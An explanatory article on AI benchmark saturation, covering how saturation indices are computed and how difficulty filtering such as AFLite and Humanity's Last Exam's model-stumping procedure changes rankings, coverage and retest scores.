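# Benchmark saturation and selection effects: how filtering for difficulty changes what AI benchmarks measure

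## What a benchmark score measures and when a benchmark is saturated

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use it to compare models, developers publish the results when they release a model, and policymakers read them as a sign of how capable the systems have become. On most benchmarks, scores eventually climb until the best models bunch together near the top and the test can no longer rank them. The benchmark is then *saturated*. Its makers usually respond by dropping the easy questions, fixing or deleting the broken ones, or writing a harder test from scratch. After any of these changes, a score of 60% no longer means what it did before, even if the models haven't changed.

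An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, graded separately. The *score* is a model's overall result on the items, usually the percentage it gets right. The *construct* is the ability that the benchmark's makers set out to measure, such as mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. *Headroom* is the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable score.

A benchmark score can misrepresent the construct it is meant to measure in several ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the paper's term for the construct), a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. A model may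 reason well and still lose the mark because it wrote the answer in the wrong format; 21.1% of the benchmarks in the review require output formats that are themselves a challenge for models. A benchmark's *construct validity* is the extent to which its scores support claims about the phenomenon, and only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence for it.

Headroom is often smaller than the gap between the leading score and 100%, because some items are faulty. A *faulty item* has a wrong answer key, an ambiguous prompt, or a grader that rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones. If 6 items in 100 have a wrong key, a model that answered every item correctly would score about 94%. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*. A leading model at 91% would then have about 3 points of headroom rather than 9.

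A benchmark measures the strongest models less precisely when too few of its tasks are beyond their ability. METR, a Berkeley research group, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so too few harder tasks remained to establish an upper limit. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

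### An average over chosen items

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's n items as a random sample from an infinite supply of possible items. A model's result on item i is sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is its average result on that item over many attempts and εᵢ is the random variation in a single attempt. The benchmark score s is the mean of the sᵢ, and it estimates μ, the mean over the whole supply. When each item is marked right or wrong, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 500 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. Most published comparisons ignore this uncertainty, and Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they studied came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

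A benchmark score can refer to either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact items in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which items the benchmark's makers happened to pick. In *New Report*, its announcement of the work, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

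People who cite a benchmark usually want the generalized figure, but Miller's formula gives it only if the benchmark's makers drew the items at random. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 7.0% of benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, while 46.2% selected items at least partly by some rule and 12.3% took all their items from a readily available dataset. For example, AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on it would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

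A benchmark score estimates how a model would do on the population of items that the makers' selection process would produce. If they keep only items that meet some condition K, the score estimates the model's mean result on items that meet K instead of its mean over all items. Suppose a pool holds 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, and a model gets 95% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right. It scores 82% on the whole pool. If the makers delete the easy items, the same model scores 30%. Both scores are accurate, but each describes the model's performance on a particular set of items rather than its ability in general.

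Even when a benchmark's items are fixed, its average score doesn't show how consistently models answer each question. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more from question to question. On the logic problems, a model was more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

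*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data. It raises accuracy on the published items (benchmark accuracy) but not on new items of the same kind (generalized accuracy), because a model that has memorised an item can answer it without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier findings on contamination. Balloccu and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Deng and colleagues blanked out parts of test questions and found that GPT-4 and Claude restored the missing text far more often than expected of models that had not seen the questions. One remedy is to keep the items secret, and NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 that uses datasets closed to model developers for this reason,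 according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### From release to replacement

Benchmarks tend to go through a cycle, and people select items at four points in it: when they collect the items, when they filter them against current models, when they clean out faulty ones, and when they design a successor. The makers begin by writing or gathering items according to some idea of what belongs. Often they then test the items on existing models and discard those the models can already do. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test of specialist academic knowledge, tried every question on leading models and removed any that a model answered correctly, as SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) reports. After release, developers work to raise their models' scores on the test, and scores rise. Auditors look for faulty items, frequently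 among those that strong models still fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and the makers repair or remove them. When the top models' scores bunch together, someone builds a *successor benchmark* with harder items. Humanity's Last Exam's makers created it as a successor because models were scoring near the top of older academic tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

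Three of these four selections depend on how models performed on the items. The scores before and after selection therefore describe populations of items that differ in a way related to the models being tested.

### Saturation and stagnation

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues had already charted 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), and found that a large fraction moved quickly towards near-saturation. They described the plateaus but gave no numerical criterion for identifying them, and Akhtar and colleagues set out to supply one.

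Under their definition, a benchmark is *saturated* when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the benchmark is *stagnated*. Stagnation may reflect a weakness that all current models share, noise in the evaluation, or a test too coarse to register real differences. It can also end. In their June 2026 slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles on which models clustered below the ceiling until a new kind of model scored higher. The definition doesn't include human performance, because human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and a test can keep separating models well after they pass the human level.

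If a test is valid and covers a clearly defined ability, scores bunched at its ceiling can mean that models have mastered that ability, which Akhtar and colleagues count as real progress. A benchmark of three-digit addition, for example, should saturate. Saturation is a problem when scores bunch because the test can't detect real differences between models, or because models have learned to exploit quirks in the items. Akhtar and Reuel argue that the worst case is saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability has been settled.

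### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation using only a leaderboard and the number of items, n. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions.

1. Replace n by an effective sample size, the square root of n: m = n^0.5.
2. Compute the standard error of the difference between the two models: SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m).
3. Divide the gap by it to get the normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
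4. Convert the range to an index between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that. A rating of "high" therefore requires a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors.

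An illustrative benchmark has 500 items, a top score of 80.9% and a fifth-highest score of 76%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the formula treats the test as if it had about 22 items. The standard error of the difference is then 12.3 points, R is 0.049/0.123 = 0.40, and S is 0.85, which is high saturation. With an exponent of 1 instead of 0.5, the formula counts all 500 items and gives the ordinary standard error of 2.6 points, so R rises to 1.89 and S falls to 0.03.

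All the models answered the same items. If they tend to miss the same ones, much of the chance variation from the selection of items affects their scores equally and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Miller therefore recommends a *paired* comparison, item by item. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE₁² + SE₅² − 2·r·SE₁·SE₅), where r is the correlation between the two models' results. With r = 0.5, a value Miller uses in an example, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

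| Treatment of the same two scores | Standard error of the difference | R | S | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.5 (the default) | 12.3 points | 0.40 | 0.85 | High |
| Exponent 1 | 2.6 points | 1.89 | 0.03 | Low |
| Exponent 1, paired, r = 0.5 | 1.8 points | 2.66 | under 0.001 | Very low |

The same leaderboard yields three different classifications, and this example is not unusual. In Akhtar and colleagues' sensitivity table, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same band when the exponent is raised from 0.5 to 1.

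Akhtar and colleagues say that they adopted the square root to keep the index from depending too strongly on test size, but it makes a larger correction than the measurements below suggest is needed. Counting fewer than n items is reasonable, since questions about the same passage, or translations of the same question, do not supply independent evidence. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. That is equivalent to having about 1,000 independent questions, whereas the square-root rule would count 98. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing for the broader finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for this would multiply them by 1.7 to 2.5, while the square root multiplies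 them by 4.7 on a 500-item test.

Setting the exponent to 1 does not fix the index, though. If five models had exactly equal ability and independent luck, the gap between best and worst would still average about 1.6 standard errors of the difference. The formula turns a gap of that size into an S below 0.1, which counts as "low saturation". This problem affects one of the paper's own showcase examples. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The index for MATH-500 is 0.92 by default but 0.14 with exponent 1, even though the leader misses only four questions. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed benchmark where the leaders score about 79%, drops only from 0.99 to about 0.70. Exponent 1 therefore makes MATH-500 look much less saturated than LiveBench, although it has almost nothing left to measure and LiveBench's leaders are still some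 20 points short of a perfect score.

The order is wrong because the formula doesn't require scores to be near a ceiling, which is half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as being at the ceiling. They acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores, and they describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation even though its index places it in the "very high saturation" band. S measures how tightly the top five scores are packed relative to an enlarged error bar. That is useful to know, but somebody still has to look at the scores and estimate the noise ceiling before calling the benchmark saturated.

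### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those with at least five appearances, clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards. They added some from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps in areas such as multilingual testing. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, language, answer format and how its makers produced the items, and a second annotator reviewed each entry.

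Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Given how the index works, this can safely be read as showing that the leading models' scores were tightly bunched on nearly half of the benchmarks under the default setting. The count of 29 combines exhausted tests like MATH-500 with stagnated ones like LiveBench.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weaker than the abstract of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* suggests. Of the benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The mean saturation index rose from 0.51 to 0.52 to 0.60 across the age groups, a trend the paper describes as modest and not statistically significant. The evidence for age is stronger in a regression that includes all the recorded properties, where age and test-set size have the most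 consistent effects and the model accounts for 88% of the variation in the index. But a close fit is easy to get with 60 benchmarks and nine kinds of predictor, so it is weak evidence about how the next benchmark will fare. Developers have plausibly had more time to optimise against older tests, but Akhtar and colleagues say that their analysis does not identify the mechanism.

Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, partly because of how saturation is measured. The standard error shrinks as the number of items grows, so adding items raises R and lowers S even if the scores stay the same. If the illustrative benchmark had 10,000 items instead of 500, with the same two scores, S would fall from 0.85 to 0.49. Longer tests do separate models better, and the advice to build them is sound, but it follows from the arithmetic of standard errors and would have held whatever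 the 60 benchmarks looked like.

Age also explains several other apparent effects. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also older, averaging 48.9 months against 32.9. Much-cited benchmarks had higher saturation indices, but the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for age. The 40 of 60 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated, but they were also markedly older. There was no visible difference in score bunching between multiple-choice and open-ended tests.

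Expert curation has somewhat better support. Benchmarks written by experts had lower indices than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert designs that had stayed unsaturated through long exposure. But the groups differ strongly in age (p = 0.0017), so the comparison depends heavily on how well a sample of this size can match them. Experts also often write items specifically to defeat current models, and a test selected that way will look durable for a time whoever wrote it. The resistance doesn't last forever, as the ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, verified a score of 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

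Benchmark makers hide test items to prevent contamination. A hidden test will still saturate when models acquire the skill it measures, but its high scores are then better evidence of that skill than the same scores on a public test, because memorised answers are a less likely explanation. The claim by Akhtar and colleagues that is most likely to mislead is therefore that hiding the data gives no protection against saturation. They base it on the finding that private test sets saturate much like public ones, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks are private (another version of the paper counts 8). Even if none of the four had been among the 29 saturated benchmarks, on a simple count that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so complete protection would still have missed the usual threshold for significance.

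## Filtering out the items that current models can solve

The quickest way to restore headroom is to remove the items that current models get right. In *adversarial filtering*, a benchmark's makers choose one or more *adversary models* and keep only the items those models fail. They can filter an existing dataset, have people write new items against a live model, or invite submissions and reject those the models can answer. Scores drop immediately, but the choice of adversary model affects which systems score well afterwards.

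### AFLite

Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) in *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of commonsense problems. They designed it to remove items that a model can answer from *artifacts*, accidental regularities in the way people wrote them. In natural language inference, for example, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. If writers tend to use "not" in second sentences that contradict the first, a model can often guess the label from the second sentence alone.

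Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, set out the algorithm in general form:

1. Train a language model on a small sample of the items, then discard the sample. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers, its *representation*. WinoGrande's makers used 6,000 of their 53,000 items for this and had 47,000 left to filter.
2. Split the remaining items at random. Train a weak classifier, usually a linear one, on the representations in one part and have it predict the answers in the other. Repeat with many random splits.
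3. Give each item a *predictability score*: the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions, counting only classifiers that did not train on that item.
4. Remove the k items with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than k reach a threshold τ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than k items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models reason about the order of events, used 20 logistic regressions as the weak classifiers and removed training items that scored above 0.8. An item that 10 out of 12 classifiers predict correctly scores 0.83 and is removed, while one that 9 out of 12 predict correctly scores 0.75 and is kept.

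AFLite removes items whose answers a linear classifier can predict from a language model's representations, on the reasoning that such items probably contain artifacts. Le Bras and colleagues used it to cut SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, from 550,000 items to 182,000. The best model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, but they report that human performance remained high.

### Writing items with a model in the loop

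Benchmark makers can also have people write items against an adversary model. The writers see immediately whether the model gets an item right, and they have an incentive to keep trying until the model fails. Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI this way in three rounds. The adversary was BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Before each round, they retrained the adversary on existing inference data and all the items written so far. Kiela and colleagues built an ongoing platform, Dynabench, for this approach. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) quotes Dynabench's documentation, which gives as reasons for the change that static benchmarks saturate, contain artifacts and invite overfitting.

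The resulting items were hard for most models and especially hard for the adversary. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a range of models on Adversarial NLI after training them on ordinary inference data. On the first round's items, about half the models did no better than chance, which is about a third correct on these three-way questions. On the later rounds' items, nearly all were at chance except the largest models of the newer DeBERTa family. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on those items because the writers had looked for ones on which its preferred answer was wrong. The tested copy had not trained on the same data as the adversary, so it probably inherited the errors from the pretrained model that both started from.

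### Submit and reject: Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to open submissions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees. The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper.

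Contributors supplied a question, its answer and a written solution, and the organisers' system tested the question on several models. It used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for questions with an image, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions. GPT-4o also graded the models' answers.

According to the paper's appendix, a question with a short exact answer passed the filter only if every model got it wrong. Multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam, passed if no more than one model got them right, to allow for a lucky guess. The main text says instead that the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The two rules can conflict. If one of four models correctly answers a five-option question with an image, the average is 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing, so the question would pass under the appendix's rule but fail under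 the main text's.

The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong went on to human review. Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, because the organisers encouraged contributors to alter a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for instance by changing the number of answer choices. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements, and in a second round organisers and selected reviewers chose the final set. Phan and colleagues released a version with 3,000 public questions in January 2025. After audits and public error reports, the current version has 2,500, and the organisers keep a further set private.

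Paying people to stump models rewards any question that models fail, whether or not it is intellectually difficult. An obscure fact, a trap in the wording or a long calculation for a model without a calculator may take a contributor much less work to find than a deep problem. The organisers anticipated this and told reviewers that stumping a model did not make a question good. The second-round rubric had one category for both easy questions that models got wrong and questions that were artificially difficult, such as those with heavy arithmetic.

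The instructions did, however, allow trivia if it was difficult, and a question below graduate level could be acceptable if the model failed it. One published sample asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. This is a fair test of specialist anatomy, but failing it is weak evidence about a model's ability to reason. After release, the organisers used models with search tools to flag questions whose answers might be online. They removed the questions whose answers were easy to find, which left in those about facts that are hard to look up. Scores stayed about the same after the removals.

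### Eighteen adversary models and four tests

The most systematic evidence on how the choice of adversary affects a test comes from the AFLite experiments by Phang and colleagues. They took 18 models from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and four datasets. MNLI and SNLI cover natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice commonsense questions. For each dataset, they built 18 filtered tests, using each model in turn as the adversary, then ran all 18 models on each test. They changed AFLite so that its weak classifiers trained only on the training data, so the test items did not influence the filter applied to them.

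Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. When the strongest DeBERTa model was the adversary, no model scored above 45% (chance is 33%). The drop was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where the models had started with lower scores. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger, possibly because strong adversaries remove some items that only weak models find hard.

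The order of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. It changed most on MNLI and SNLI, while stronger models still tended to score higher on the two commonsense sets. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, but also that some instability is to be expected when most of the remaining items are too hard for every model. On MNLI, the 18 models' scores spanned ten points, so neighbouring scores were 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items remained after filtering, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could reorder many models with neighbouring scores.

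When each model was tested on items filtered with its own pretrained base, almost all fell in rank, typically by several places, and none rose. Only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, kept their rank. Chance does not explain this pattern, because random noise would have raised some of the lower-ranked models.

Filtering also raised the share of items that people disagreed about. Five crowdworkers had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the adversary, the lower their agreement on the items that remained. The items removed in the first pass had consistently high agreement. A low-agreement item may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter does not distinguish between these cases. If the disagreement is legitimate, marking a model wrong for giving the minority label is a poor measure of its understanding.

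These models are old and small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Phang and colleagues trained each one on the task before testing it. Today's large language models usually answer from a prompt, and benchmark makers filter by checking the answers directly, so the effects may be much larger or smaller now. But the reason for the penalty on related models still applies, because it depends only on models sharing errors with the adversary.

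### How filtering distorts rankings and coverage

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and B fails 120 of the 200 items that A fails. Model C answers only 750 correctly, but its errors are unrelated to theirs. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 200 items that A fails, A scores zero, B gets 80 right, and C gets about 150.

| Model | All 1,000 items | Only items A fails | Only items B fails |
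|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A and B are equally good, but their order depends entirely on which one was the adversary. C is the worst on the full pool but comes first on both filtered tests. Bowman and Dahl warn that this gives researchers a reason to build models that are different but not better. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the adversary or just by making different ones, since filtering has removed the items that would expose those different errors. They suggest that someone could do this on purpose by pretraining a model on data that the adversary wasn't trained on.

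Their other main objection is that filtering removes whole skills from the test. If the adversary is very good at a skill, nearly all the items that need it disappear, even though the skill is still part of the task. For example, a reading test might have 400 items on negation, 300 on dates and 300 on what pronouns refer to. If the adversary gets 99% of the negation items right, 50% of the date items and 30% of the pronoun items, filtering leaves 4 negation items, 150 date items and 210 pronoun items. Negation falls from 40% of the test to about 1%. A later model that could not handle negation at all would lose up to 40 percentage points on the original test but only about one on the filtered version.

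Filtering can also remove whole tasks. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, asked researchers to submit tasks in 2019 but excluded most of them because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of human crowdworkers on them. The remaining tasks were therefore ones on which BERT was weak. A low score on such a collection shows that models have weaknesses, but not how much of language understanding those weaknesses affect.

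### Did Humanity's Last Exam favour models outside its filter?

If filtering lowers the scores of the models used to filter, those models should have scored worse at release than comparable models that weren't used. Phan and colleagues tested both kinds of model on Humanity's Last Exam, which allows a rough check. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could not process images.

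| Model | Used in the filter? | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | not tested | 13.4% |

Models that weren't used to filter the questions show no consistent advantage. Grok 2 is best compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also answer without long reasoning first, and its score falls in the middle of theirs. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 by 0.7 points on the current version, but this difference could easily be chance because, with roughly 2,150 text-only questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored lower than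 o1, even though o1 and two closely related models were used to filter the questions.

Only o3-mini is clearly ahead. Its lead over o1 comes mostly from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% against 7.4%, and physics. It did worse than o1 in the humanities, at 5.2% against 8.8%. If o3-mini had benefited from not being used in the filter, its advantage should have been more even across subjects, so greater mathematical ability is the more likely explanation. Still, eight models are too few to rule out a modest bias. A proper test would compare models used in the filter with other models that score similarly on unfiltered exams. Phan and colleagues also caution against reading much into small differences between scores this close to zero.

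### How far repeated rounds can drive progress

Supporters of model-in-the-loop collection hope that many rounds will fix what one round misses, with models improving as developers train on the failures and writers find new ones. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines how far this process can improve models, not whether its scores are fair.

In their main model, developers can always reduce the error rate to some small ε on any dataset they receive, but no lower. In each round, they train a model to that error rate, and annotators then find all the cases it gets wrong. The organisers build the next dataset by mixing the original data and every set of failures so far in equal parts. After the last round, the models from all the rounds vote on each answer.

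If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough for a perfect result, because no later model would repeat an earlier one's mistake and at least two of the three votes would always be right. If ε is positive, the vote fails only where at least two models are wrong. The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of all cases. Those cases make up half of the second model's data, so the second model can get at most a share 2ε of them wrong without exceeding its overall limit of ε. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. Bounding the other two pairs in the same way gives a total error of at most 11ε², if the original data are representative. For example, if ε is 1%, the combined error is at most 0.11%.

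Further rounds aren't guaranteed to reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues prove that it can remain at ε²/8 or above however many rounds there are and however the organisers weight the data. Models can forget old cases because each new set of failures shrinks the older sets' share of the mix, which lets a model get more of the old cases wrong and still meet its target. If ε is 1% and the mix has 100 equal parts, a model could fail one of the old sets completely.

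Wrong or arbitrary labels make the problem worse. If more than a fraction ε of the data has random labels, no model can learn those items, so annotators keep finding them among the failures. Shirali and colleagues show that these items soon make up a substantial fraction of the benchmark.

Organisers can reduce the guaranteed error to the order of ε³ by running the three-round process three times, feeding the failures of each combined model into the next run. This design takes nine rounds of annotation and provably cannot guarantee an error below ε³/2.

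The process might still work in practice without the theoretical guarantee, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated it on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. They kept only items that a base model had classified correctly, which made a perfect score possible. Averaged over 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the error levelled off above zero. Experiments with human writers have had mixed results. According to Phang and colleagues, Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial data improved performance on other adversarial sets but reduced it on data from elsewhere, while Wallace and colleagues found better performance after many rounds.

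The theory is a good reason not to expect steady gains from adding rounds alone. But it assumes a fixed ε, and larger models and better training can lower ε whatever the benchmark's design, so the theory does not set a limit on AI progress.

### The case for filtering

The strongest reason to filter is that unfiltered scores can be badly inflated. Le Bras and colleagues demonstrated this using artificial data with a known shortcut. They arranged two classes of points in concentric circles, which a linear classifier cannot separate, and then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed their class. With those features, the linear classifier could solve the task. After AFLite removed most of the points with extra features, the task again required a model that could draw a curved boundary.

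Their results on real data are encouraging but less uniform. They trained one model on all of SNLI and another on the filtered third, then tested both on HANS, a set of items designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. Filtering raised accuracy from 28.2% to 46.3% in one category and from 21.7% to 38.5% in another. On questions that needed world knowledge, the filtered data also beat the full set, but a random sample of the same size beat both. On questions about who did what to whom, filtering lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 69.9%. The benefit was largest where shortcuts were the main problem, as the defenders would predict, but these results do not show that filtering improves understanding in general.

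Le Bras and colleagues also dispute the idea that filtering narrows a dataset. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the monarch butterfly pictures that AFLite kept were more varied than those it removed, and included one of a cocoon. Bowman and Dahl, however, expect filtering to reduce diversity. Both can be right, since removing near-identical pictures makes a dataset more varied, but filtering can also reduce variety by removing every item that tests a skill models have mastered.

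Resolving the disagreement depends on knowing how the adversary got an item right. Deleting the item improves the test if the adversary used a shortcut, but damages it if the adversary used the skill that the test is meant to measure. AFLite tries to separate the two cases by using weak classifiers, but those classifiers work from the language model's representations. As the language model improves, its representations capture more of an item's meaning, and a linear classifier can then read off answers that took real understanding to produce. Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries tended to remove more items in the first pass, which is consistent with this concern. AFLite's rationale is therefore most convincing with a weak adversary, but benchmark makers who want headroom have good reason to use a strong one. Checking models' answers directly, as Humanity's Last Exam did, doesn't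 separate shortcuts from skill and leaves that to the reviewers.

A varied panel of adversaries helps more with the ranking problem than with the coverage problem. If the makers in the earlier example keep only the 120 items that both A and B fail, A and B tie at zero, as two equally good models should, but C still gets about 90 right. Filtering with a panel is therefore fair among its members but still favors outsiders. This advantage should shrink as the panel becomes more diverse, because an item that very different models all fail is more likely to be hard for any model. That may be why the outsiders gained so little on Humanity's Last Exam.

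Phang and colleagues discuss such a panel and expect it to reduce the bias against any one model, though it would require much more computing. It would not fix the excess of disputed items, since every adversary they tried on MNLI and SNLI selected for such items. They advise benchmark makers to evaluate a wide range of models on a filtered test and not to judge its difficulty by the adversaries' scores.

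## Why filtered benchmarks start near zero and rise fast

The models used to filter a benchmark score at or near zero on the items that remain. Their scores can then hardly fall, and they often rise quickly. Part of the rise may come from retesting, because the models failed some items through bad luck and get them right on a second try. This can raise a score even if the models haven't improved. Part may come from the remaining items being similarly difficult, so that a modest improvement brings many of them within reach together and looks larger on the percentage scale. The models may also have become much better.

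### Retesting the same model

Language models often answer the same question differently on different tries. If a benchmark's makers keep every question that a model fails once, they keep the questions it can never solve and some that it usually solves, and it will get some of the latter right when it tries again. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of questions or models chosen for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when retested.

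We can calculate the size of the effect by assuming that the model's chance p of solving an item varies across the pool as a Beta(a, b) distribution. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean a/(a + b).

1. In the full pool, the density of p is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1).
2. If the tries are independent, the chance of failing an item k times in a row is (1 − p)^k.
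3. Among the items that the model failed k times, the density is proportional to the product of these, p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b+k−1), which is a Beta(a, b + k) distribution.
4. The mean of that distribution, a/(a + b + k), is the model's expected score on the next try.

With a = b = 0.5 and a pool of 1,000 items, the model scores 50%, so it fails about 500 items on a single try. If the makers keep those 500 and retest the unchanged model, it solves about 125 of them, or 25%. If they keep only the items it failed five times in a row, about 246 remain and the expected score is 8.3%.

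The effect depends heavily on how consistent the model is. In each row below, the model would score 50% on the unfiltered pool.

| Pool | Retest score after one failure | After five failures |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.05 (nearly the same result on every try) | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| a = b = 0.5 | 25% | 8.3% |
| a = b = 5 (a lot of luck on every item) | 45% | 33% |

These numbers are illustrations, since a and b are convenient choices, not estimates from data. The calculation also assumes that the model, prompt and grader stay the same. Independence is a reasonable assumption when a model samples its answers at random. It matters less at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, because the model then mostly repeats its answers and belongs near the top row.

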